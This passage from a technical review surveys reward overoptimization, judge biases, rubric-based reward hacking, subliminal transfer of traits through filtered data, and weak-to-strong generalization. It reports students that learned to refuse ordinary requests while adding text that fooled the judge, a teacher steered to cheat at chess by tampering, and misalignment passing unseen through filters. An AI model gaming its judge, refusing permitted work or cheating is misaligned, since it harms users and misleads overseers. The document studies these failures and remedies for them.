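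$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n = 16$ the divergence is 2.773 − 0.938 ≈ 1.84. It grows slowly with $n$, reaching 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and about 10 for the best of 60,000.

The gold score rose at first and later fell, although the proxy score went on rising. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ and the original model's average gold score set to zero, two simple curves fit the results:

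$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at the start, and $\beta$ sets how fast the proxy's mistakes offset that improvement. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to the original model's level at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then confirmed it up to $n = 60{,}000$.

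Larger proxies and more labels both led to better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 labelled pairs, proxies of every size did little better than chance. The size of the model being optimized mattered less. Gold scores for a six-billion-parameter model and a 1.2-billion-parameter one peaked at almost the same divergence. Reinforcement learning diverged much further than best-of-n for the same improvement, so one can't compare the two methods by $d$.

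The pattern also appears beyond this setting. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to training methods that have no separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes later theoretical work in which a rise followed by a fall is inevitable for a broad class of methods that select among outputs, including best-of-n.

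Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which the quality of outputs follows a normal distribution. With $M$ labelled pairs and a divergence of at most $K$, the attainable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

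Selection beyond $K \approx \log M$ therefore gains nothing and risks overoptimization. Adding labels raises this limit slowly. Going from a thousand pairs to a million doubles $\log M$, which raises the attainable gain by only 41%.

They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, up to 300,000 labelled pairs and best-of-$n$ with $n$ up to 8,192. The rule accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score, and it still held when random noise had flipped a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, growth with $\log M$ fitted about as well as growth with $\sqrt{\log M}$, so the exact form of the growth is less certain than the fact that it is slow.

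### Why the winning score is too high

Even a judge with no bias overstates the quality of what it selects. Suppose that quality $X$ is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and that the judge's score is $S = X + Z$, where the noise $Z$ is normal and independent of quality, with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$. Then $X$ and $S$ are jointly normal, and the expected quality at a given score is a straight line with slope $\mathrm{Cov}(X,S)/\mathrm{Var}(S)$. Because the noise is independent of quality, the covariance is just $\sigma^2$, while the variance of the score is $\sigma^2 + \tau^2$. Hence

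$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid S = s] = \mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}\,(s - \mu)$$

If quality and noise both have a standard deviation of 10 points, the slope is one half and scores have a standard deviation of 14.1. On average, the highest of 16 scores is 1.77 standard deviations, or 25 points, above the mean, while the true quality of that output is only 12.5 points above the mean. The judge doesn't tend to overrate any particular output, but noise probably raised the score of the one that ranked highest.

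The same thing happens when the scoring is exact but the test is small. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had models rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model proposed four rewrites, tried them on a fixed set of questions and kept the best if it beat the current version. With 16 questions, the final score on those questions was 13 to 20 percentage points above accuracy on 600 held-out questions. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. Many of the improvements were real but smaller than they looked. In sorting questions by type, loops with only 16 questions still gained about 14 points on the held-out questions.

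But independent normal noise can't explain why the gold score eventually falls, because the slope in the formula is always positive, so a higher proxy score always means higher expected quality. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to proxies that fail on outputs unlike those they were trained on. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, for example, a proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

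### Many rounds with one judge

A filter can help in the first rounds and do harm later without any change in the judge. Suppose that 70% of a teacher's outputs are good, 25% are plainly bad, and 5% are bad in a way that happens to please the judge. The judge accepts 95% of the good outputs, 5% of the plainly bad ones and all of the pleasing ones. A student imitates the accepted outputs exactly, then serves as the teacher for the next round. After $k$ rounds its success rate is

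$$\rho_k = \frac{0.70 \times 0.95^k}{0.70 \times 0.95^k + 0.25 \times 0.05^k + 0.05}$$

| Rounds of filtering | Outputs that are good (%) | Outputs the judge accepts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the teacher) | 70.0 | 72.8 |
| 1 | 91.4 | 93.8 |
| 2 | 92.6 | 95.3 |
| 20 | 83.4 | 95.8 |
| 60 | 39.2 | 98.0 |

The acceptance rate rises steadily, but success peaks after the second round, and from the 35th round on the student is worse than the original teacher.

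In *Odds Law* (2026), acceptance multiplies the odds that an output is good by the rate at which the judge accepts good outputs, divided by the rate at which it accepts bad ones. In the first round the judge accepts 21% of bad outputs, which multiplies the odds by 4.6. Most of the bad outputs that survive are the pleasing kind, so in the second round it accepts 81% of them and the factor drops to 1.17. In the third it accepts 99% and the factor is 0.96, so acceptance slightly lowers the odds. The judge's error rate on the original teacher's outputs is therefore a poor guide to its error rate on a later student's.

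The damage comes from the systematic part of the judge's error. If the judge had instead accepted every bad output with the same 21% probability, two rounds would have brought the success rate to 98%, and more rounds would have raised it further.

The example assumes that the judge makes a fresh decision each time it evaluates an output. If it always gave the same output the same verdict, an exact student would reach 91.4% after one round and stay there, because the judge would accept everything the student produced. Real judges fall between these two cases. Sixty rounds of filtering would be unusual, but reinforcement learning can apply one judge over hundreds of steps. A student trained on a single round of filtering, like Heyman and Vandeputte's, is more likely to be on the rising part of the curve.

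A single round can still let in many bad outputs when the problems are hard. Suppose a judge accepts every good solution and 5% of bad ones. If the teacher solves half of its problems, about 5% of the accepted solutions are bad, but that share rises to 49% if the teacher solves only one in twenty.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found this pattern in mathematics. They took solutions that an automatic checker had accepted and grouped them by how many attempts the model had needed to produce both an accepted and a rejected solution. People and two language models examined the accepted solutions.

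| Attempts needed | Bad solutions found by people (%) | By a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model (%) | By a 72-billion-parameter model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28.0 | 11.8 | 6.7 |
| 3–4 | 35.0 | 18.4 | 9.5 |
| 5–8 | 49.0 | 24.4 | 12.6 |

Rao and colleagues describe many such solutions as lucky guesses, with a correct final answer but faulty reasoning. More sampling didn't help in training either. When an eight-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on pairs of accepted and rejected solutions, raising the number of attempts per problem from 2 to 16 tripled the number of pairs, but the model's average score on five benchmarks fell from 21.7 to 20.7.

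### Training against a model judge

For medical advice or scientific explanations, developers often have a language model grade answers against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. The reward is the weighted share of criteria the answer meets. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model this way with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models from different companies rescored the answers using the same rubrics.

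With the weak judge, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score soon levelled off. At each checkpoint, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria the student had just begun to get credit for. On medical questions, the share of these that all three panel members rejected grew from 39% to 65% with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. The two judges made similar kinds of mistakes, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, but the weak judge made about seven times as many.

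A better judge doesn't help with what the rubric leaves out. The panel preferred the strong-judge student to the untrained model on 85.8% of medical prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the student gained 1.07 points in completeness but lost 0.85 in factual correctness and 2.91 in conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, and it is much easier to list what an answer should include than every way it could go wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues present the link between this weighting and the student's losses as a correlation, since they didn't train with rebalanced rubrics.

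A gold judge can also fail to detect overfitting. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated Gao's design with language models in both roles. The gold judge was GPT-OSS-120B, and smaller Qwen3 judges learned from its scores. When the smaller judges gave a score directly, every student's gold score eventually collapsed. Making these judges larger delayed the collapse, but neither that nor a penalty on KL divergence prevented it. When the smaller judges had learned from the gold judge's reasoning to reason before scoring, the gold score kept rising.

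The students had learned to refuse ordinary requests and to add text that misled the judge into approving the refusal. One of them also beat the baseline model about 90% of the time in creative writing on a separate benchmark judged by GPT-4.1. The experimenters discovered the trick by reading the outputs.

Agreement with the gold judge on ordinary outputs would not have predicted how students trained against each judge turned out. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, an eight-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 89.3 and a direct-scoring judge with a rubric scored 89.7. Students trained against the direct-scoring judge visibly failed under the gold judge, while students trained against the reasoning judge fooled the gold judge.

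### Known biases of model judges

*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) describes three well-known errors that a student can learn. Swapping the order of two answers can change a judge's choice (position bias), judges tend to prefer longer answers (length bias), and some prefer their own writing (self-preference). An experimenter can turn position bias into random error by shuffling the order. Shuffling does not remove length bias, so a student can still learn it.

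Estimates of self-preference vary widely. *UDA* (2025) compared how models rate their own answers with how other judges rate them, and found differences from −38% to +90% on one benchmark. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT and Claude judges also gave higher scores to other models from their own family, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found family effects of only −2.8% to +3.8%.

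A model may prefer its own answers because they are better or because it is biased towards them. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes studies that separate these reasons by using tasks with checkable answers or by adjusting for quality. Either preference could favour a student trained on text written by the judge or a related model, as on AxBench.

On ordinary outputs, the best model judges agree with people fairly well. The model judges in Mahmoud and colleagues' panel scored 79 to 81 out of 100 on a measure of agreement with expert graders, about as high as the experts' agreement with one another. But Rao and colleagues' model judges found only about a quarter to a half as many bad solutions as people did among those a checker had already accepted. The two results aren't directly comparable because the tasks and judges differ, but a filter's output is more like the solutions Rao and colleagues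 tested.

### Remedies

The simplest precaution is to evaluate the student with a judge that wasn't used in its training. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) uses two such judges, from different model families, and gives neither the training rubric. In *Autorubric* (2026), the number of perfect scores on 81 prompts rose from 21 to 30 when the same judge was used for training and evaluation, but only from 25 to 26 with an independent judge. The independent judge scored newly generated answers, so chance may account for some of the difference. Using a separate judge still doesn't guarantee a correct result, as GPT-4.1's verdicts on the misleading refusals show.

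Combining judgments reduces noise, but it does not remove an error that all the judges share. In the earlier example with 16 outputs, averaging two independent scores for each would raise the slope from one half to two thirds, and the winner's true quality from 12.5 to about 14.5 points above the mean. *RAR^2* (2026) has the judge rule on each criterion several times and drops criteria on which its verdicts are unreliable, which brought the training signal closer to expert assessments. With several different judges, a plain average may not be enough. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) found that a plain average failed to beat the best single judge, but that an ensemble beat every single judge when it gave confident judges more weight and left out answers on which the judges strongly disagreed.

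Another approach is to withhold some criteria from the student. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that no single criterion was always worth exploiting. They evaluated the students on other benchmarks with a stronger judge. On science questions, an eight-billion-parameter model averaged 50.4 late in training with full rubrics and 57.4 with about half the criteria removed at each step.

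Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. The model trained on full rubrics peaked at 67.5, about ten points above the late average with dropout, so stopping training at that peak would have helped more. Finding the peak requires the stronger judge, which costs about twenty times as much per token but only has to score occasional checkpoints.

Human labels are the most direct check, and a modest number can be enough. In the filtering example, an estimate of the success rate after twenty rounds from 100 labelled outputs would have a standard error of about four points. That should be precise enough to show that the rate is well below the judge's 95.8%, but not to tell the second round from the third. Similarly, Hu and Tang found that testing the first and last instructions on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, but a single estimate was still typically off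 by about six points.

New labels can also retrain the judge as the student changes. Gao and colleagues worked out what their reinforcement-learning curve implies if one covers a distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new proxy at each:

$$R(d) = k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha - \beta \ln\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d) + \beta d \ln k$$

Four stages would therefore add about $1.39\,\beta d$ to the gold score. This assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and that distances add up across stages, which they did not test. With $\alpha$ unchanged, the loss from selecting on noise remains.

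When no second judge or new labels are available, one can limit how long the student trains. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a penalty on KL divergence had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) warns that a judge that is reliable on single outputs can accumulate false acceptances as a model adapts to the judge's feedback, and proposes a stopping rule that limits them.

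Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to tell from the student itself when to stop training. They sampled answers from the student with the rubric in its prompt, then compared the probabilities it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the student learns to behave as if the rubric were in its prompt, much as in context distillation. With the weak judge, the difference was smallest within 100 training steps of the panel's highest score, while the weak judge's own score kept rising almost to the end. But this signal can't detect a fault in the rubric. With the strong judge, the difference kept shrinking to the end of training, even though the panel preferred the untrained model when it judged without the rubric.

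## Traits that pass through a filter unseen

Even a judge that makes no mistakes can check only what appears in the outputs. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can acquire a teacher's trait from outputs that show no sign of it. They call this subliminal learning. *Nature* published the work in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

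### Number sequences that carry a preference

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the basic experiment on open models:

1. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves wolves, for example, and thinks about them all the time.
2. The teacher continues sequences of three-digit numbers.
3. A filter discards every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
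4. The student, a fresh copy of the same model, trains on 10,000 of the remaining replies without the system prompt.
5. The experimenters ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and in up to 50.4% afterwards, depending on the training settings. The effect varies a lot between animals, and a preference for dolphins did not transfer at all.

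Cloud and colleagues' controls rule out some simple explanations. In GPT-4.1 nano, shuffling the numbers across replies, which keeps every number but destroys the order, sharply reduced the effect. A model given thousands of the sequences in its prompt, but not trained on them, could not identify the animal. The preference for owls also did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

Animal preferences are simple, and a short prompt can produce them. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested more complex traits in *Beyond Owls*. They steered a teacher to cheat at a chess task that a model can win only by tampering with the game, then trained students on the teacher's probabilities over number sequences. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of unsteered or randomly steered teachers. In another experiment,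 the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Its student, trained only on numbers, answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with male names. The students always showed the traits less strongly than their teachers did.

### Misaligned teachers

Cloud and colleagues also used a misaligned teacher, meaning one that gives harmful answers. According to Nature Asia's Japanese-language summary (2026), students trained on its number sequences gave harmful answers too, even though a filter had removed numbers with negative associations.

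In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect with more ordinary text. They trained Llama-3.1-8B teachers to respond harmfully in one narrow area, such as medical advice, after which the teachers gave misaligned answers 83.3% of the time. The teachers then answered harmless questions on other subjects, and a judge removed any answers that looked misaligned. Students trained on the remaining text gave misaligned answers 57.6% of the time, compared with 6.7% for the original model.

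Some of this may come from slightly bad advice that the judge missed. Mathematics problems leave less room for that, and the rate there was only 25.6%. But the rate still reached 21.8% in another test, where the students trained on reference solutions to those problems that the teacher had not written, so only the teacher's token probabilities could carry the trait. A student of an aligned teacher would be a better baseline here than the original model, because training on mathematics could itself change how a model answers other questions.

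With on-policy distillation, where the student writes the text and the teacher only scores it, the rate on the harmless questions was 67.2%. The teacher might have been rewarding occasional harmful answers from the student, so Askin and colleagues filtered the student's answers before each update, which removed 15% to 20% of them. After equally long training, the students were as misaligned as those trained without the filter. With the same training methods, aligned teachers restored misaligned students to nearly their original behaviour.

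### The theorem for a small training step

Cloud and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a student that starts from the same weights as its teacher can't move away from the teacher's trait. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) works through the algebra for a small image classifier, and the core is only a few lines long.

Let $a$ be the direction in which a small change to the starting weights most quickly reduces the loss on the trait. The teacher takes one small step of size $\varepsilon$ in that direction. Let $J$ be the matrix that gives the effect of each weight on the model's outputs for some unrelated inputs, such as requests for numbers. The teacher's outputs on those inputs then shift by about $\varepsilon J a$. If the student takes a step of size $\eta$ to reduce its squared distance from the shifted outputs, its weights change by

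$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\varepsilon\,J^\top J a$$

and its loss on the trait changes by about

$$-\,a \cdot \Delta\theta = -\,\eta\,\varepsilon\,\|Ja\|^2 \le 0$$

Suppose the model has two weights and one output, with $a = (3, 1)$ and $J = (1, 2)$. Then $Ja = 5$, and the student moves in the direction $5 \times (1, 2) = (5, 10)$. This is quite different from the teacher's direction, $a$, but their dot product is $3 \times 5 + 1 \times 10 = 25$, which is $(Ja)^2$. A square can't be negative, so the student's loss on the trait can't rise.

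If the two models start from different weights, each has its own $a$ and $J$, so the square becomes a product of two different numbers. If $Ja$ is 5 for the teacher and −5 for the student, imitation weakens the trait in the student. The student also has to close the gap between the two models' original outputs, which is unrelated to the trait. Transfer can still happen, but it is no longer guaranteed.

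The theorem covers only one small step, and it allows the change to be zero, which happens if the trait does not affect the outputs on the unrelated inputs.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether the argument holds for longer training. Their teacher model learned to classify handwritten digits with ten of its outputs, while three extra outputs received no training. A student model with the same starting weights learned to match only the three extra outputs, on images of random noise. The student then classified 55% of real digits correctly, where guessing would give 10%. On 78% of training steps, its update pointed very slightly towards better digit classification. When Kitkana and Arora removed that component from each update, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student matched the extra outputs as well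 as before. This remedy worked here, but it requires knowing the trait in advance and having data to measure it.

### How a prompt's trait could reach the student

A prompted teacher hasn't taken a training step, so the theorem doesn't directly cover the original experiment, which used a system prompt. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the prompt acts much like a steering vector. A vector for cats makes the model mention cats more often, but it also shifts the model's choice of numbers in arbitrary ways that depend on the model's weights. The filter removes the mentions of cats and leaves the shifted numbers. A student that learns to reproduce those numbers learns a similar vector, which makes it mention cats too. A different model would need a different vector to produce the same numbers, and that vector would probably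 have nothing to do with cats.

In support of this, when Blank and colleagues removed the vector from the prompted teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference. Across 16 animals, transfer correlated at .75 with how well the vector worked for ordinary steering. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found a similar one in other models that was no longer detectable after accounting for how strongly the teacher preferred the animal.

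Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found a clear copy of the teacher's vector in students of steered teachers, but not in students of prompted ones. This differs from what Blank and colleagues found for prompted teachers, but both findings could be correct because the two studies used mostly different models and defined the vector differently. Blank and colleagues took the average effect of the system prompt, while Hadley and Gultepe took the model's activations when it was asked to talk about the animal.

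### How much the models must share

Tang and colleagues tested which shared properties matter. They used Pythia, a family of small language models with versions that differ only in their starting weights or in the order of their training data. The table covers students trained on a teacher's number sequences. A run counts as a success if the student's preference exceeded every control student's. The last column gives the median gain among successful runs only.

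| What teacher and student share | Successful runs (%) | Median gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97 | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16 | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19 | 0.8 |

All four success rates are well above chance, so shared starting weights are not strictly necessary, though they still make a large difference. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after training so long that the students had become worse at modelling ordinary language.

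The numbers themselves may partly explain why transfer between models is possible. Tang and colleagues replaced each teacher's sequences with random draws that preserved only how often each number occurred. These draws still produced 40% to 92% of the original same-model transfer in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo, another model family. This contrasts with the shuffling result in GPT-4.1 nano, so the signal may take different forms in different models.

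With on-policy distillation, sharing a model gave no consistent advantage. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. However, this signal was less well hidden, because the student learned from the probability the teacher gave the word "bear" at every position, even though the text contained no bears. In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, excluding animal names from the loss sharply reduced transfer within the same model. In a similar test from a 160-million-parameter Pythia model to a larger one, the exclusion removed nearly all transfer. The transfer that remains without the obvious words may therefore still depend on a shared model.

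The effect also depends on training settings, though less than early results suggested. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of all the weights, and Blank and colleagues could not produce it with plain gradient descent. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) used steered teachers to produce it without LoRA and, separately, with plain gradient descent. Tang and colleagues produced it in a small Pythia model by training all the weights with plain gradient descent.

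The system prompt used in testing can also hide the effect. Nief and colleagues' student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers under Qwen's default system prompt, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt. A developer who tests under one system prompt could easily miss unwanted traits that appear under another.

### What this means for copies of a prompt

A student that copies a prompt usually shares its teacher's base model, as in context distillation and in Heyman and Vandeputte's experiments on personality traits. Hidden transfer through text is strongest when the two models share a base. The student may therefore still have learned other traits even if every training response passed a filter for sycophancy and coherence.

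The teacher and student are the same model apart from the teacher's prompt, so the only new traits the student can learn are effects of that prompt. An instruction to avoid commas probably has few side effects, but a company's system prompt might ask for both a formal tone and a preference for its own products. A student trained only on formal replies that mention no products might still acquire the preference. Inspecting the training data may not reveal this. Hadley and Gultepe found traces of the trait in the model's gradients on numbers from a steered teacher, but not on numbers from a prompted one.

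Researchers have tested whether a steering vector can acquire a hidden trait, but only in simple cases. Hadley and Gultepe froze the model and trained a single vector at one layer on the filtered numbers. The vector acquired the animal preference more strongly than a student trained with LoRA when the teacher was steered, but did not reliably acquire it when the teacher was prompted. Morgulis and Hewitt recovered a close match to a steered teacher's vector from the numbers that teacher generated, but their preliminary attempts with prompted teachers failed.

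This is mildly reassuring for Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), whose teacher is prompted. But both studies trained their vectors to predict text, while the most successful version of PSR learns to match the prompted model's activations. A side effect of the prompt could therefore reach the student without leaving any trace in the text. PSR can also steer every layer and vary its strength by token, so it has more room for a second trait than one constant vector does. Still, it has only one direction per layer, and the wanted trait may use most of that room.

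Neither study tested PSR, but a test would take few resources. One could add "You love owls" to a prompt that asks for formal writing, train PSR on formal replies that mention no animals, and ask the steered model for its favourite animal. A second student, trained in the same way from a prompt without that sentence, would serve as the control.

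## Weak supervisors training stronger models

Most of the students so far were the same model as their teacher or a smaller one. But developers expect that people will have to judge the work of models that are better at the task than they are. Someone who can't follow a million lines of code can't reliably label it safe or dangerous. Weak-to-strong generalization, in which a stronger student outperforms the weaker supervisor whose labels trained it, might make such labels good enough.

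Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI began the experimental work on this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using a small model in place of the human supervisor. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. They also fine-tuned the larger model on correct labels to see how well it could do with good supervision. The models came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute.

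Burns and colleagues report the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

The ceiling is the accuracy of the larger model when it is trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered 15 of the 30 points between supervisor and ceiling, so the PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student only matches its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it is as accurate as if it had been trained on correct labels.

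### Results on language, chess and human preferences

Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every pairing, but by widely varying amounts. On 22 language classification tasks, in areas such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, the PGR was above 0.2 even for the widest gaps in compute and often above 0.5 for the largest students. On chess puzzles, it was near zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 0.4 when supervisor and student were close in size. In reward modelling, where the model predicts which of several ChatGPT replies a person preferred, it was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2. This result is the least encouraging because reward modelling is the only one of the three tasks that developers use to train assistants.

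Plain fine-tuning rewards the student for repeating the supervisor's mistakes. To counter this, Burns and colleagues added a confidence loss, a second training term that reinforces the student's own predictions even when they contradict the label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It made smaller students slightly worse, perhaps because their own predictions were less reliable.

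In chess, it helped to train students of intermediate sizes first, with each one labelling puzzles for the next. This helped little on the language tasks and not at all in reward modelling. Reward models improved by 0.1 to 0.2 when the student first trained on the text of the conversations, without the preference labels.

The students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. They agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. In reward modelling, when the gap between student and supervisor was wide, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have added 0.15 to the PGR, but finding that moment requires correct labels. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them.

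### Mistakes the student cannot represent

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) attributes the gain to pseudo-label correction and coverage expansion, where a pseudo-label is a label that a model supplies. If a supervisor mislabels three of every ten film reviews of a certain kind, a student that can't tell the ten apart has to give them all the same label, and it learns the correct one because seven of the ten have it. With coverage expansion, the student also gives that label to similar reviews that the supervisor couldn't label.

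Like GPT-4o's scattered mistakes on plotted curves, these errors can cancel even if the supervisor mislabels the same three of the ten reviews every time, as long as the student's features don't distinguish those three from the other seven. If the supervisor mislabels all ten, the student learns the mistake.

In regression, one can work out the size of the gain exactly. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, restate a result that Charikar and colleagues proved in 2024. Write the correct answers as a function $f$ of the input and the supervisor's answers as $g = f + e$, where $e$ is the error. Suppose the student is a linear regression on fixed features that can represent $f$. With unlimited data and squared-error training, it ends at $Pg$, the function closest to $g$ among those it can represent. Since $Pf = f$, the student's error is $Pe$. The rest of the supervisor's error, $Qe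 = e - Pe$, is at right angles to $Pe$, so by Pythagoras' theorem

$$\|e\|^2 = \|Pe\|^2 + \|Qe\|^2$$

The left side is the supervisor's mean squared error and $\|Pe\|^2$ is the student's, so the student's error is lower by $\|Qe\|^2$. Since $Qe = g - Pg$, this reduction is exactly the mean squared difference between the supervisor's answers and the student's.

For example, let the truth be $y = 2x$, so the correct answers at $x = 1$ and $x = 2$ are 2 and 4. The supervisor answers 5 both times, so its errors are 3 and 1, and their squares sum to 10. A student that can only learn a rule of the form $y = bx$ fits these answers best with $b = 3$, which gives 3 and 6. Its errors are 1 and 2, and their squares sum to 5. The student does worse than the supervisor at $x = 2$ but better overall. Its improvement of 5 equals its squared distance from the supervisor's answers, $2^2 + (-1)^2$. The lesion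 readings in the first section follow the same rule. The fitted number's mean squared error was 3.5 lower than the clinician's, and its mean squared distance from the readings was also 3.5.

If the student can't represent the truth, the gain shrinks by $\|Qf\|^2$, the error the student would make even with perfect labels. The gain is negative whenever this error is larger than the error the student avoids by dropping the supervisor's mistakes.

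Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, extend the regression result to a KL-based measure of error, for which the gain is at least as large as the disagreement. For classification they prove a more pessimistic bound. If $\mathcal{E}$ is the KL divergence from the correct answers and $D$ is the divergence between supervisor and student, then

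$$|\mathcal{E}_{\text{student}} - \mathcal{E}_{\text{supervisor}}| \le C\sqrt{D}$$

for some constant $C$. The student can't beat its supervisor by much without disagreeing with it, yet training on the supervisor's labels consists of reducing $D$. The bound is also symmetric, so a large disagreement leaves just as much room for the student to be worse.

### Regularization, priors and pretrained features

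*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) analyses three ways a student can outperform its teacher. The first is better regularization. The paper uses ridge regression, which penalizes large weights so that the model fits less of the noise in its data.

A case with one weight shows the idea. Suppose the true weight has an average square of 1, and the supervisor's estimate adds independent noise with a variance of 1. The supervisor's expected squared error is 1. A student that multiplies the estimate by $s$ has an expected error of

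$$(1-s)^2 + s^2$$

which is smallest at $s = 0.5$, where it is 0.5. The student has halved the error without any knowledge of the truth beyond the likely sizes of the weight and the noise. If the supervisor had already halved its estimate, any further shrinking would do harm. A student that multiplied it by 0.9 would raise the error from 0.5 to 0.505.

Moniri and Hassani prove the corresponding result for models with many weights. A student can't outperform a supervisor whose penalty is at or above the best value. If the supervisor's penalty is below that value, a student with more training examples than weights can always outperform it by using a small enough penalty of its own. A student with more weights than examples loses some of the supervisor's information, so its penalty must fall within a certain range, and sometimes no penalty works.

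A student can outperform even a perfectly tuned supervisor if its prior, its built-in expectation about which weights matter, suits the task better. Suppose a supervisor estimates two weights with a noise variance of 1 each, and the squares of the true weights are 3 and 0. If it has to multiply both estimates by the same factor, the best factor is 0.6 and the total error is 1.2. A student that keeps the first shrunken estimate and sets the second to zero has a total error of 0.84. Moniri and Hassani suggest that a student could get such a prior from its architecture or its pretraining.

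In their third mechanism, the student learns an easy, task-specific feature from the supervisor and already has a hard feature from pretraining, which the supervisor never learned and so could not have taught. This comes closest to the hope of Burns and colleagues that a model which can write complicated code also knows enough to judge whether the code does what the user asked, and that weak labels only need to bring out this knowledge.

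One experiment gives some support for this. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, was trained on correct labels. It was right 72% of the time on the original models and 78% after the models were fine-tuned on weak labels. Fine-tuning on correct labels gave 82%. Fine-tuning on weak labels evidently made the right answers easier to read from the activations, including for some questions the student answered wrong.

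The other mechanisms need no hidden knowledge, and some don't even need a stronger student. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, show in linear regression that a student can filter out noise left over from the supervisor's training, even when the two have the same architecture. A positive PGR is therefore weak evidence that the student has drawn on knowledge its supervisor lacks.

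### Why more data can remove the gain

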